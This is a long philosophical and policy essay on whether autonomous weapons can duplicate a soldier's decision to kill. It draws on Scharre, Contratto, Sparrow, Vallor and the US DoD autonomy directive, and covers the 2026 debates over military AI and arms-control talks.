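# Whether a machine can duplicate a soldier's decision to kill

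## The claim, the profession and the decision to kill

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades, mostly for use against missiles and radars, and artificial intelligence now makes it practical to build others that could attack people. Much of the public argument about them concerns safety, law and arms races. A narrower dispute among officers, lawyers and philosophers concerns the decision to kill, which is the choice, in a particular case, whether to use lethal force against a particular person or group. Some believe this decision depends on something in the human soldier that no machine can have. Others think there is no such thing, or that soldiers would kill fewer of the wrong people without it.

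### The girl with the goats

Paul Scharre served in Afghanistan as a US Army Ranger and later led the Pentagon group that drafted the first American policy on autonomous weapons. His book *Army of None* (2018) begins with a patrol in 2004. His team was taking cover in the mountains when a girl of five or six approached with a couple of goats. She walked in a loop around the soldiers and kept glancing at them. *Book review* (Burt, 2018) recounts that the soldiers realised she had a radio and was reporting their position to Taliban fighters. Scharre himself adds that the idea of shooting her never came up, the detail that made the story a standard example.

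Burt calls the girl an enemy combatant whom the soldiers were allowed to shoot. The law arguably did allow the shot, but she was a civilian. Under the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the rule has no minimum age. In guidance issued in 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of this body of law, treats passing on an enemy's position for an attack as direct participation and accepts that even children can lose their protection this way. But it makes an exception for people who are wholly unaware of the part they are playing, which might include a child of five. Under the guidance, soldiers should also use no more force than the situation calls for, though some military lawyers reject this restriction.

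Scharre thinks that shooting her would still have been wrong, and that a robot built to follow the law of war to the letter would have done it. The second claim is overstated, because the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but rarely requires them, so a robot that held fire would also have obeyed it. The case does show that the soldiers were acting on some standard beyond lawfulness, and that anyone who builds a machine for such a situation must get that standard from somewhere. But it is one man's account of one patrol, so it doesn't show how often soldiers in that position hold fire.

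### The military profession

People who see more than ordinary decency in the team's restraint often attribute it to the soldiers' profession. The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the best-known definition of that profession in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He considered an occupation a profession if its members have expertise, responsibility and a corporate identity. The officer's expertise is the management of violence, the skill of directing an organisation whose function is to apply force. The officer is responsible to society, which is the client, and may use this skill only for society's benefit. Corporate identity means that officers form a separate body with its own standards of entry and conduct, and judge one another by those standards.

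Under this definition, only officers are professionals. Huntington thought enlisted soldiers practise a trade because they apply violence rather than manage it. A Ranger patrol consists mostly of enlisted soldiers, so most of the people who spared the girl were outside the profession as he defined it, and belonging to it cannot be what held them back. A broader definition serves the argument better, in which the military profession is the people, whatever their rank, whom a society entrusts with expert and accountable use of force on its behalf.

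John Hackett, a British general who had fought at Arnhem, described soldiers as serving under an unlimited liability in his 1962 lectures, *The Profession of Arms*. Unlike other employees, a soldier of any rank accepts that duty may require being killed. Hackett also believed that the work makes moral demands on the whole person. He told an audience at the US Air Force Academy in 1970 that a bad man could be a superb artist or a first-rate scientist, but could not be a good soldier.

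A machine might plausibly acquire the expertise, but Hackett's liability is harder to transfer. The team accepted a higher chance of dying when it let the girl walk away with her radio, whereas a drone, on the usual view, loses nothing when it is destroyed. Huntington and Hackett described what kind of people soldiers are, or ought to be. Neither showed that a particular decision to shoot or hold fire is worse, or illegitimate, when something other than such a person makes it, and anyone who uses the profession to argue against autonomous weapons has to show that.

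### The decision to kill, step by step

The decision to kill has several parts, and machines are much better at some of them than at others. A person or machine must first detect a possible target, which on the mountainside is a small figure moving with animals. The next step is to identify the figure as a child, the animals as goats, and the object she is carrying as a radio. Identification can account for most of the difficulty, since the same child without the radio is a goatherd.

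Then someone must judge whether an attack would be lawful. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects, apart from the exception already described for civilians who take a direct part in the fighting. In case of doubt, soldiers must presume that a person is a civilian. Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and reasonable commanders can disagree about how they compare.

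Proportionality would not have protected the girl, however. The rule covers only harm to protected civilians, so if she had lost her protection by scouting, her own death would not have counted. With no bystanders on the bare hillside, there would have been almost no other civilian harm to weigh. Neither rule, therefore, kept the team from firing. They held back at the last step, when a soldier who may lawfully fire decides whether to do so.

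The five-step sequence also simplifies what happened. Scharre's team did not list shooting among their options, find it lawful and then reject it. A machine that ran through all five steps and ended at "hold" would have behaved as the team did but reached that result differently. Whether that difference matters is one of the main points in dispute.

In a modern force, no single person takes all of these steps. Sensors, analysts, software, lawyers and commanders each handle part of what the armed forces call the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes treating the whole chain as a weapon system and changing the definition of an autonomous weapon to match. The proposal has some merit. If software finds the target, identifies it and ranks it above others,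 and an officer has a few seconds to approve the strike, a human has formally decided, but most of the judgement came before the officer saw anything.

### The argument

The view that machines cannot take this decision can be set out as an argument in five lines.

1. There is a human element: something in the human being that is essential to the military profession.
2. The decision to kill requires this element.
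3. No machine can have it.
4. So no machine can duplicate the decision to kill.
5. So no one may delegate the decision to kill to a machine.

Line 4 follows from the three premises above it if "duplicate" means the same thing throughout. The word has at least three meanings, and the case of the girl with the goats shows how they differ.

A machine would duplicate a good soldier's conduct if it fired and held fire in the same cases as the soldier would. On the mountainside, a weapon would only have to recognise the girl and not fire. A crude rule, such as a ban on firing at anyone below a certain height, would be enough. But in other cases that rule would spare short adults who are about to kill and allow the weapon to fire at a tall boy of eleven. Matching good soldiers in all cases is therefore much harder than matching them on the mountainside.

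To duplicate the soldier's reasons, the machine would have to hold fire because of what makes shooting her wrong: she is a small child, adults have put her up to something she can barely understand, and her life matters. The height rule spares her, as a jammed rifle would, but it has no connection with any of these reasons.

To duplicate a soldier's standing, a machine would have to be someone who can answer for the act, take blame or honour for it, and have something to lose. Recognising children accurately would not give it that standing. If one of the Rangers had shot the girl, the army could have investigated him, a court could have tried him, and he would have had to live with it. By letting her go, the team's members ran a risk for her sake and can take some credit.

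The premises make different claims depending on whether the human element means conduct, reasons or standing. If it means conduct, the claim that the decision requires it is a prediction that anything without it will sooner or later shoot when it should not, and a machine with a good enough record would be strong evidence against that prediction. If it means reasons, the argument depends on what it is to act on a reason and whether a machine could ever do so, which a record of hits and misses cannot settle alone. If it means standing, machines seem to lack it for now, since no army can court-martial a drone. But then it is less obvious that the decision requires the thing that fires to have standing, because a commander could answer for what the weapon does. An advocate who defends the third premise by appealing to standing, and then concludes that machines will shoot the wrong people, has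 switched from standing to conduct.

The step from line 4 to line 5 has a separate problem. People who speak of a bar to handing over the decision may mean that a machine cannot make it or that it is wrong to let one try, and either can be true without the other. Suppose a weapon would always spare the girl and every child like her. Someone might still think it wrong for her life to depend on a program's output, in which case the bar is moral and good performance does not remove it. Now suppose that no machine can spare her for the right reasons, but that machines acting on no reasons would kill fewer children than soldiers do. Duplication in reasons would then be impossible, but using the machines might be permissible, perhaps even required.

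So line 5 also needs the premise that people may not give machines a decision that machines cannot duplicate. This is false in general. A pocket calculator does not duplicate a bookkeeper's understanding of arithmetic, yet no one objects to using it. The advocate has to explain why killing is different. Contratto looks for the explanation in the nature of the military profession, while the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller denies that any human element is an obstacle to giving machines the decision.

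### Practice in late 2026

Some weapons that select their own targets are already in service. Once its crew has set it to automatic, the Phalanx gun on American warships detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles by itself. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal, then dives on the source. Both target objects, though a strike on a radar may kill people nearby. There is less evidence of machines choosing human targets. A UN panel suggested in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya without an operator's control, but it did not establish that the drones had chosen and killed anyone on their own. In Ukraine and Gaza, humans still control AI-assisted weapons remotely, according to NPR reporting cited in Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*.

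American policy on autonomous weapons rests on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in its January 2023 version. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in the text. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same two points about the earlier version.

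The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise targets and time the shot, but an operator must have selected the individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks rather than a type of tank. A weapon that makes the selection itself is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can override it. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects, such as Phalanx, are exempt from the review.

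Most of these provisions concern conduct. Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an adaptingenemy, and that it finishes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or stops or requests further input. Standing stays with people, since the department's personnel remain responsible for the AI they use, and whoever authorises or operates the weapon must do so with care and within the law. No provision concerns a machine's reasons for acting. A weapon that spared the girl because of a height rule would be acceptable under the directive if it passed the tests. A weapon whose rules allowed it to shoot her would also be acceptable in principle, provided that the lawyers and the three officials approved.

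This text is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the order came as the Pentagon was pushing AI-powered systems into large operations, such as those in Venezuela and Iran, and made Democrats in Congress worry that the administration wanted to undermine safety protocols and human input.

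The rest of the Pentagon's planning points towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April. In it, the Pentagon envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, and says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told reporters that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, according to the memo, the new command is due to reach its initial capability by October 2027.

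Oversight is less consistent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

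No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. In November 2026 its member states met in Geneva and agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. They did not agree to negotiate a binding one, though *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief as saying this remains possible. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision.

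The ICRC regretted the outcome and wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. One of its reasons is about conduct: a machine may fail to tell a surrendering or wounded soldier from a fighter, though this could become less of a problem as machines improve. The other is an ethical objection, which Banner and Backbone quotes from an ICRC legal adviser, to having an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions at all. Greater accuracy would not remove that objection.

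The two kinds of objection are easy to confuse in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. In February and March 2026 the department responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions, and the dispute then went to court. Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons could easily be read as a belief that a machine should never decide to kill.

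Anthropic's own statement gives a different reason. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote as the company's chief executive that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI systems are not reliable enough to power them and the guardrails they would need do not exist yet. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable. A later statement, quoted by TechCentral.ie, also cites reliability as the reason for the weapons exception.

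The February statement comes closer to the idea of a human element in one sentence, where Amodei wrote that without proper oversight such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. He still objects that the machines would judge badly, and he proposes oversight and better engineering as the remedy. In the terms of the numbered argument, Amodei holds that present machines cannot match the soldier's conduct and leaves open whether later ones could. He argues from principle about the other exception, mass domestic surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values, an objection that a more reliable model would not remove.

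## The case that only members of a human profession may decide to kill

Better engineering could answer Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons, but not the objections of some officers. Michael Contratto, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel and test pilot who had flown B-52s on several operations, wrote *The Decline of the Military Ethos and Profession of Arms* (2011) as a student at the Air War College. He assumed that the machines would work and still wanted to forbid their use in attack.

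### What Contratto grants

Contratto considers weapons that carry out every step of the kill chain on their own programming once someone has sent them into the combat zone. He leaves out defensive systems such as Phalanx, which he thinks self-defence justifies. He asks whether the remaining weapons could satisfy just war theory, whether anyone could answer for what they do, and whether their use is compatible with the ethics of the military profession. He thinks good law and doctrine could resolve the first two questions, so the case against the weapons rests on professional ethics.

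He concedes a great deal in one of his footnotes, which describes robots that observe the rule of distinction better than most riflemen could. An American drone secretly drops 2,000 tiny robots over a base that houses 10,000 enemy troops. Six months later the United States declares war for just reasons and activates half of the robots. Each takes a DNA sample, checks it against a stolen database of enemy soldiers, and kills only if it finds a match. A thousand soldiers die, the United States threatens to do the same again within the hour, and the enemy sues for peace.

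Some critics of autonomous weapons fear that leaders who risk no soldiers will go to war too easily. Contratto shares the worry but replies that it would count equally against cruise missiles, and that whether a war is just depends on the reasons for it. Others doubt that software could ever apply distinction and proportionality. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks it could do so better than soldiers, and cites a US Army survey of soldiers in Iraq as evidence of how troops behave. Contratto expects early failures and wants slow, heavily tested development, but he accepts Arkin's claim for the sake of argument.

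To assess blame, he compares the robot with a cruise missile launched from several hundred kilometres away. In both cases, a human activated the weapon and the enemy is dead. The outcome is also the same whether a part fails in the missile or the robot mistakes a civilian for a soldier. He would hold the commander who used the robot accountable and the manufacturer partly liable.

### What the profession would lose

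Contratto then objects that no individual soldier is responsible for the act of killing at any point in the robot's kill chain. This can be consistent with what he has just granted, despite seeming to retract it. The commander may be responsible for sending the weapon even if nobody decides which people it kills and which it spares, whereas someone did pick the cruise missile's target.

Contratto turns to writers on the military profession to show why that gap matters. He takes from Don Snider, a scholar of the US Army as a profession, the idea that professions are human institutions that deal with a society's gravest concerns, and that a soldier's expertise includes reasoning well about decisions of great moral weight. Contratto infers that a profession that gives away the hardest decisions in its field has little left to be expert in. He also takes from the sociologist James Burk the claim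 that professionals need moral autonomy to be held responsible for what they do. Burk calls this autonomy a precondition of responsible obedience, and Snider had used the point against Huntington, who put loyalty and obedience first among the military virtues. Contratto concludes that if soldiers pass their moral autonomy to computers, they also pass on much of the responsibility that ties them to the nation they serve.

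Anthony Hartle, who wrote on military ethics, thinks that the main mark of a professional is a particular moral relationship with society. One purpose of a professional code is to authorise acts that the work requires but that would normally be wrong. Doctors may prescribe dangerous and addictive drugs, lawyers may conceal a client's crime, and soldiers may kill. Contratto says that soldiers should be no more eager to give up this responsibility than doctors would be to give up operating, or judges to give up judging.

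The comparison with doctors weakens the case for reserving the decision to a human profession. Patients want to get well, so if a machine operated with fewer deaths, a surgeon who insisted on operating to preserve the profession would be putting colleagues before patients. The comparison with judges supports the case better. We might want a human judge even if software reached more accurate verdicts, because a defendant is owed a hearing, and reasons from someone with the authority to give them. But a soldier gives the enemy no hearing, so if a machine wrongs the person it kills, it must be for some reason other than the loss of a professional's attention.

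On Huntington's account, the profession's client is society. Contratto himself asks whether armed forces would be obliged to develop machines that spared their soldiers and committed fewer war crimes, and he cites the federal law that requires commanders to look after the welfare of their troops. He answers that promises of such machines deserve scepticism, especially early on. But a page later he assumes that the machines do meet that standard, and he leaves the question unanswered. An officer who accepts his conclusion has to be ready to say that some soldiers and civilians should die so that the profession can keep its moral character.

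Contratto's best reply is that society needs this character. He closes with Hackett's remark that a military institution can be a well from which a nation draws moral refreshment. A more practical argument would be that governments need people who understand force from experience, who can advise against using it and can take over when the machines face a situation nobody planned for. If delegation ruined those people, a country might lose more in later wars than it saved in this one. But Contratto offers little evidence for that prediction beyond his fear of "ethical laziness" and of robotics engineers in white coats taking the officer's place.

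### Risk and the licence to kill

Contratto also worries that soldiers who face no danger will have few chances to show courage. This worry reflects a larger claim, that soldiers may kill only because they may be killed. In peacetime a person may usually kill only an attacker, but in war a soldier may shoot an enemy driver who has never threatened anyone. The legal scholar Paul Kahn explained this difference by mutual risk in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Because each side exposes itself to the other, combatants are fair targets whatever they have personally done. Kahn's idea appears in one line of Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015), where the willingness to die "creates the license to kill". A side that kills without any risk no longer has this relationship with its enemy and is acting more like a police force, which has to show that the particular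 person it shoots has done something to deserve or require it.

If Kahn is right, an army that sends only machines loses its licence to kill because its soldiers face no risk. The same is true of much human warfare. Gunners fire at people who cannot reach them, and the crew of a Reaper drone may be sitting in Nevada. Kahn was writing after NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, in which human pilots dropped the bombs and none died in combat. A robot that fights beside infantry, however, belongs to a side whose soldiers are at risk. Kahn's argument therefore applies to one-sided war whether a person or a machine chooses the targets, and it gives little reason to object to autonomous weapons in a war between equals. A defender can answer that remote killing was already unacceptable, but that is an objection to distance, and removing autonomy from the weapon would not meet it.

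A related argument appeals to honour, which often means acting against one's own interest for a higher end. In *Risks, Robots, and the Honorableness of the Military Profession*, Olsthoorn considers whether soldiers can still do that when they run no physical risk. He starts from the political theorist Michael Walzer's view that soldiers must actively try to avoid killing civilians, as well as not intending to kill them, and must accept some danger to themselves in doing so. Drone crews cannot accept that danger. But because no one is aboard, a drone can fly low and slowly and send back detailed pictures, which may help its crew avoid civilians. Insisting on a pilot in the cockpit could put both the pilot and the people below at more risk, merely to prove that the pilot is honourable. Olsthoorn finds this unsatisfying and doubts that honour is the right vocabulary for drone warfare.

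Another reason for his doubt is how soldiers have behaved in the name of honour. Soldiers tend to care most about the good opinion of their own group, which can make them both brave and silent. In 1993 Canadian airborne troops in Somalia tortured and murdered a teenager and kept quiet about it. After US Marines shot 24 unarmed civilians at Haditha in Iraq in 2005, those involved at first blamed most of the deaths on a roadside bomb. A drone crew far from such a group may find it easier to speak up.

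The defensible part of the argument from honour is that accepting danger for someone else's sake has value, as Scharre's team did when they let the girl with the goats walk away. If a machine had taken that risk instead, the soldiers would not have earned the credit, but it would have made no difference to the girl. A commander could also order a machine to hold fire until someone shot at it, an order that few would give lightly to a human patrol.

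Major Jonathan Batt of the US Army gives the honour argument more weight. In a master's thesis, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Professional Military Ethic* (2018), Batt sorted 45 books, articles and papers by whether they supported or opposed autonomous weapons on each part of the Army's official ethic. Nearly all accepted that current law does not ban the weapons in themselves, while opponents concentrated on moral principle and military values. The count cannot show which side is right. On honour, Batt adopts the argument of two earlier authors that with no human in the loop, no one risks sacrifice, and so there is no honour. Batt also notes that a federal statute requires commanders to be vigilant in inspecting the conduct of everyone under their command, which seems impossible with a weapon that picks its own targets while out of contact. The statute refers to persons, so it does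 not strictly cover machines. But it raises a separate problem from courage, which is whether anyone can properly answer for conduct that no one could watch or direct.

### Who answers for the dead

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave this problem its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007). His premise is that fighting justly requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He thinks that killing people without meeting this condition treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died.

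He then imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine had reasons for the attack, perhaps that prisoners take resources to guard or that the bombing would frighten others, and it had not malfunctioned. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

Sparrow considers who might be punished in the machine's place. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the danger, and a machine that learns from experience can in any case make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they would an artillery officer, who accepts when giving the order that some shells may land off target. But a stray shell makes no choice, and the more the machine chooses for itself,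 the less fair it is to punish an officer for what it does.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough that we'd feel we had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a person in the moral sense. Its destruction would matter as a soldier's death does, so there would be no point in sending it to die in a soldier's place. Sparrow expects military machines to remain like child soldiers for the foreseeable future, independent enough to escape their commander's control but unable to be held responsible for what they do. Any use of them is then unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

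Sparrow uses "autonomous" in a strong sense, for a machine that has something like beliefs and values and revises them. He says the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go wrong. The Harpy drone is autonomous in the ordinary sense, yet it is clear who is responsible for launching it.

Many military writers reply that commanders can answer for more capable machines too. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter published by a US defence department institute in Hawaii, says that any gap in accountability comes from a deliberate or negligent choice by the institution. Commanders who cannot reasonably foresee what a weapon will do should not use it, and are accountable if they do. Filler points to the navy, where a captain loses her command if her ship collides with another through negligence, even if she was asleep in her cabin.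 Contratto similarly cites an editorial about a fatal collision between American warships in 1952, which called this kind of accountability cruel but necessary.

The naval example is not enough to support Filler's argument. The navy takes away the captain's command, but no court would convict her of murder for a collision that she slept through. The victims in Sparrow's example were murdered, and he asks who could justly be punished for it. A commander who used a poorly tested or poorly understood weapon could justly be punished for recklessness. But suppose the weapon had performed well for years, the commander knew its limits, and it then bombed the surrendering column for no reason anyone could have foreseen. Then the commander was not reckless, and nobody else is guilty. Sparrow accepts that war includes accidents for which no one is to blame. He objects to weapons that typically leave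 no one to blame, so the strength of his objection depends largely on how often such cases would occur.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think all that matters is how often an autonomous weapon harms civilians. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes them as treating the weapon like any engineered product, such as a bridge. If engineers properly build a bridge to withstand a once-in-500-years flood and a worse flood destroys it, no one is to blame. On this view, an army may use the weapon if it endangers civilians less than human soldiers would and the risk is as low as technology allows. The article replies that this suits only simple machines. A better-trained battalion might commit fewer war crimes than its predecessor, but a soldier in it who murders a prisoner is still a murderer. The reply is fair if the machine chooses as the soldier does, which Simpson and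 Müller need not accept.

The Gradient's own solution is to build robots that we can punish. They would feel no pain, but they would have "machine guilt", an internal state that registers a wrong act and its seriousness and changes how the robot acts in future. Humans would trigger this state by blaming the robot or by doing something like punishing it, such as disabling it in a way that expresses condemnation. People might find this natural. In one experiment, a robot wrongly told players that they had missed a target score in a game, and 65 per cent held it accountable to some degree, while no one held a vending machine accountable.

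This may be a good way to correct a robot, but it probably doesn't give the robot standing, which involves having something to lose. The essay concedes that treatment that does no harm isn't strictly punishment, and argues that if we still want the harm, we should question our reasons for punishing people. A relative of the dead soldiers could reasonably reply that she wants someone to answer to her, and that updating the robot only makes it safer.

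Even if Sparrow is right on all of these points, he has not shown that a professional must make the decision to kill. A conscript, a mercenary or an intelligence officer can stand trial just as a career soldier can. His argument supports keeping an accountable human in charge of killing, which is a weaker claim than Contratto's.

### Moral deskilling

Contratto predicted that soldiers would become morally lazy but did not explain in detail how. The philosopher Shannon Vallor does so in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). She starts from Aristotle's view that people become honest or brave by repeatedly doing honest or brave things, at first under the guidance of someone who already does them well. The practice teaches them to see quickly what matters in a situation and what to do about it. Virtue requires both this skill and caring to use it. If machines decide when to shoot, soldiers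 get no practice in deciding and so lose the skill or never acquire it. Vallor calls this moral deskilling. She compares it to what happened to factory machinists, whose craft lost its value when employers brought in automatic tools.

Vallor's argument assumes that Arkin's most hopeful forecasts come true and machines judge better than the best-trained soldiers. This doesn't weaken her argument, which concerns what becomes of the people who remain in the armed forces. She doesn't need to show that machines lack anything, so she offers no support for the five-line argument's claim that a machine cannot duplicate the decision to kill. She instead gives a reason for not handing the decision over. Her objection is pro tanto, meaning that it has real weight but stronger reasons can outweigh it, and she accepts that fewer civilian deaths would have to count against it.

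Vallor thinks it would matter if soldiers lost their moral skill, even if they no longer needed it, because she thinks the skill is worth having in itself. Many people value craftsmanship in this way, but she thinks moral skill is worth far more. She also thinks that ideals of military virtue keep soldiers within the moral community. They encourage restraint towards civilians and between enemies, and they allow a society to welcome its soldiers home. She contrasts the parades for American veterans of the Second World War with the indifference and hostility that met many who came back from Vietnam.

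A human supervisor does not solve the problem. The supervisor may have a fraction of a second to veto an attack, or dozens of machines to watch at once, and neither job teaches much about when to kill. Overruling a decision well takes expertise that people gain by making similar decisions and learning from their mistakes. Once machines make all the decisions to kill, the armed forces will have no one fit to overrule them. This is Vallor's most useful point, because so many policies rely on a human who can step in.

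Vallor opposes delegating so many decisions to machines that soldiers stop learning. She doubts that textbooks or simulators could replace real experience. She would confine automation to tasks at which human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, leave soldiers plenty of other decisions to practise on, and use AI to point out morally important features of the battlefield. An army could follow this advice and still field some weapons that choose human targets.

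It is also uncertain how much real practice the skill requires. Many soldiers have never had to decide whether to shoot someone, and armies still expect them to get it right the first time. They must therefore learn part of the skill from training, smaller decisions and the example of veterans. Vallor could answer that after a generation of automated war, there would be no veterans left who had made such decisions and could serve as examples.

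Vallor herself says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), Güneysu reports that Nigel Biggar expects soldiers to become differently skilled, and that Guha and Galliott call the loss Vallor predicts speculative. Güneysu replies that armies should expect deskilling because researchers have documented it in civilian work such as nursing, and he supports this with two case studies.

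The first case concerns American signature strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan, in which drone crews attacked people because their behaviour matched a pattern associated with militants, often without knowing their names. Several people usually watched the video and a human made the final decision, yet some strikes hit weddings and other peaceful gatherings. Güneysu concludes that weapons without a human decision would do worse, but this doesn't follow, because the mistakes could have come from the pattern-matching, the humans, or both. If the humans were at fault, the case counts against relying on them.

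His other case is Gaza, where he cites reporting by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. According to one of Abraham's sources, officers often acted as a rubber stamp, spending about 20 seconds on a target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military disputes this account and says that its analysts examine targets independently. If the account is accurate, it fits what Vallor says about supervisors, because no one learns to judge by spending 20 seconds on each target. But humans still approved the strikes, so this was not a case of fully autonomous weapons. The account also describes officers failing to use their judgement, not losing it, and no one compared their judgement before and after they began using the system. Güneysu mentions other possible causes, including the army's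 rules of engagement and its attitudes towards Palestinians, and says that more research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanisation is due to AI.

### What officers and defence writers now say

Recent military writing addresses Contratto's worry while planning for extensive use of AI. Lieutenant General Simon Stuart, then head of the Australian Army, said in an April 2025 speech that AI might bring a new age of warfare, because something other than a human could for the first time decide on the use of political violence. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, opens with this remark and argues that the profession can survive the change if it sets the rules. Its one fixed limit is that a human must control lethal force at the point where it takes effect. Like Contratto, it treats defensive guns such as Phalanx separately.

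The article also proposes practical ways to prevent deskilling. Officers would draw up their own plans to compare with the machine's, train with the AI switched off, and work through exercises in which it gives plausible but wrong advice. Australian gunners already do something similar when they check a computer's firing data by hand against maps and safety records before anyone fires. Nobody yet knows how much of this practice would be enough to preserve moral judgement, which is harder to check than a gunner's arithmetic. The article also calls for a new kind of courage, shown by an officer who challenges an AI recommendation under pressure.

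Filler is equally firm that responsibility belongs to humans, but places the human decision earlier. In fast combat no one may have time to intervene, so a commander exercises judgement when approving the kinds of target and setting the limits within which the weapon operates. If the weapon stays within those limits, the commander has delegated only the task of carrying out the decision. Unlike Contratto, Filler also argues that a commander who refuses a well-constrained AI system that would have spared civilians has dirty hands too, because the civilian deaths were foreseeable and avoidable.

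The two positions differ on whether approving a category of targets amounts to deciding to kill the people in it. Filler's commander can certainly answer for the result. But a commander who had authorised attacks on anyone reporting the position of Scharre's team by radio would have made a girl of five or six a target without knowing she existed.

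## The case that killing requires moral judgement and the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) argues that better-drafted orders would not be enough for a machine facing cases like the girl's. A machine has only rules to go on, the paper argues, and no set of rules, however long, would get every case right. It adds that even a machine that made no mistakes would kill for no reason. The three philosophers are not hostile to military robots in general. In 2010 Strawser had argued that armies have a duty to use drones where these spare their own soldiers needless risk. The three wanted objections to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove and that would not also apply to driverless cars.

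### Morality without a rulebook

Moral judgement is codifiable if someone could write it as a finite set of rules that gives the right answer in every case. The legal scholar John Danaher reduces the argument from codifiability to three lines in *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015).

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
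3. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.

An objection to autonomous weapons also needs the premise that whoever decides to kill must be capable of moral judgement. Purves and colleagues take this premise from just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight.

The second premise has a long history. Aristotle thought that general statements about conduct hold only for the most part, and that knowing what to do in a particular case takes practical wisdom, a trained ability to see what matters. He compared correcting a law in an unforeseen case to using the lead rulers of the builders of Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. John McDowell revived the idea in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). However subtle the moral code, he wrote, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy went further, holding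 that the same fact can be a reason for an act in one case and not in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you had stolen it from a library.

Few philosophers go as far as Dancy, and the argument doesn't require them to. Purves and colleagues also cite defenders of moral principles who accept that people need judgement to apply them. John Stuart Mill thought that any rules of conduct people could devise would need exceptions. W. D. Ross, who drew up a list of basic duties, said that when duties conflict a person can only study the situation and form a considered opinion. But these views support less than the second premise. People might need judgement to apply principles even if some very long procedure would reach the same verdicts.

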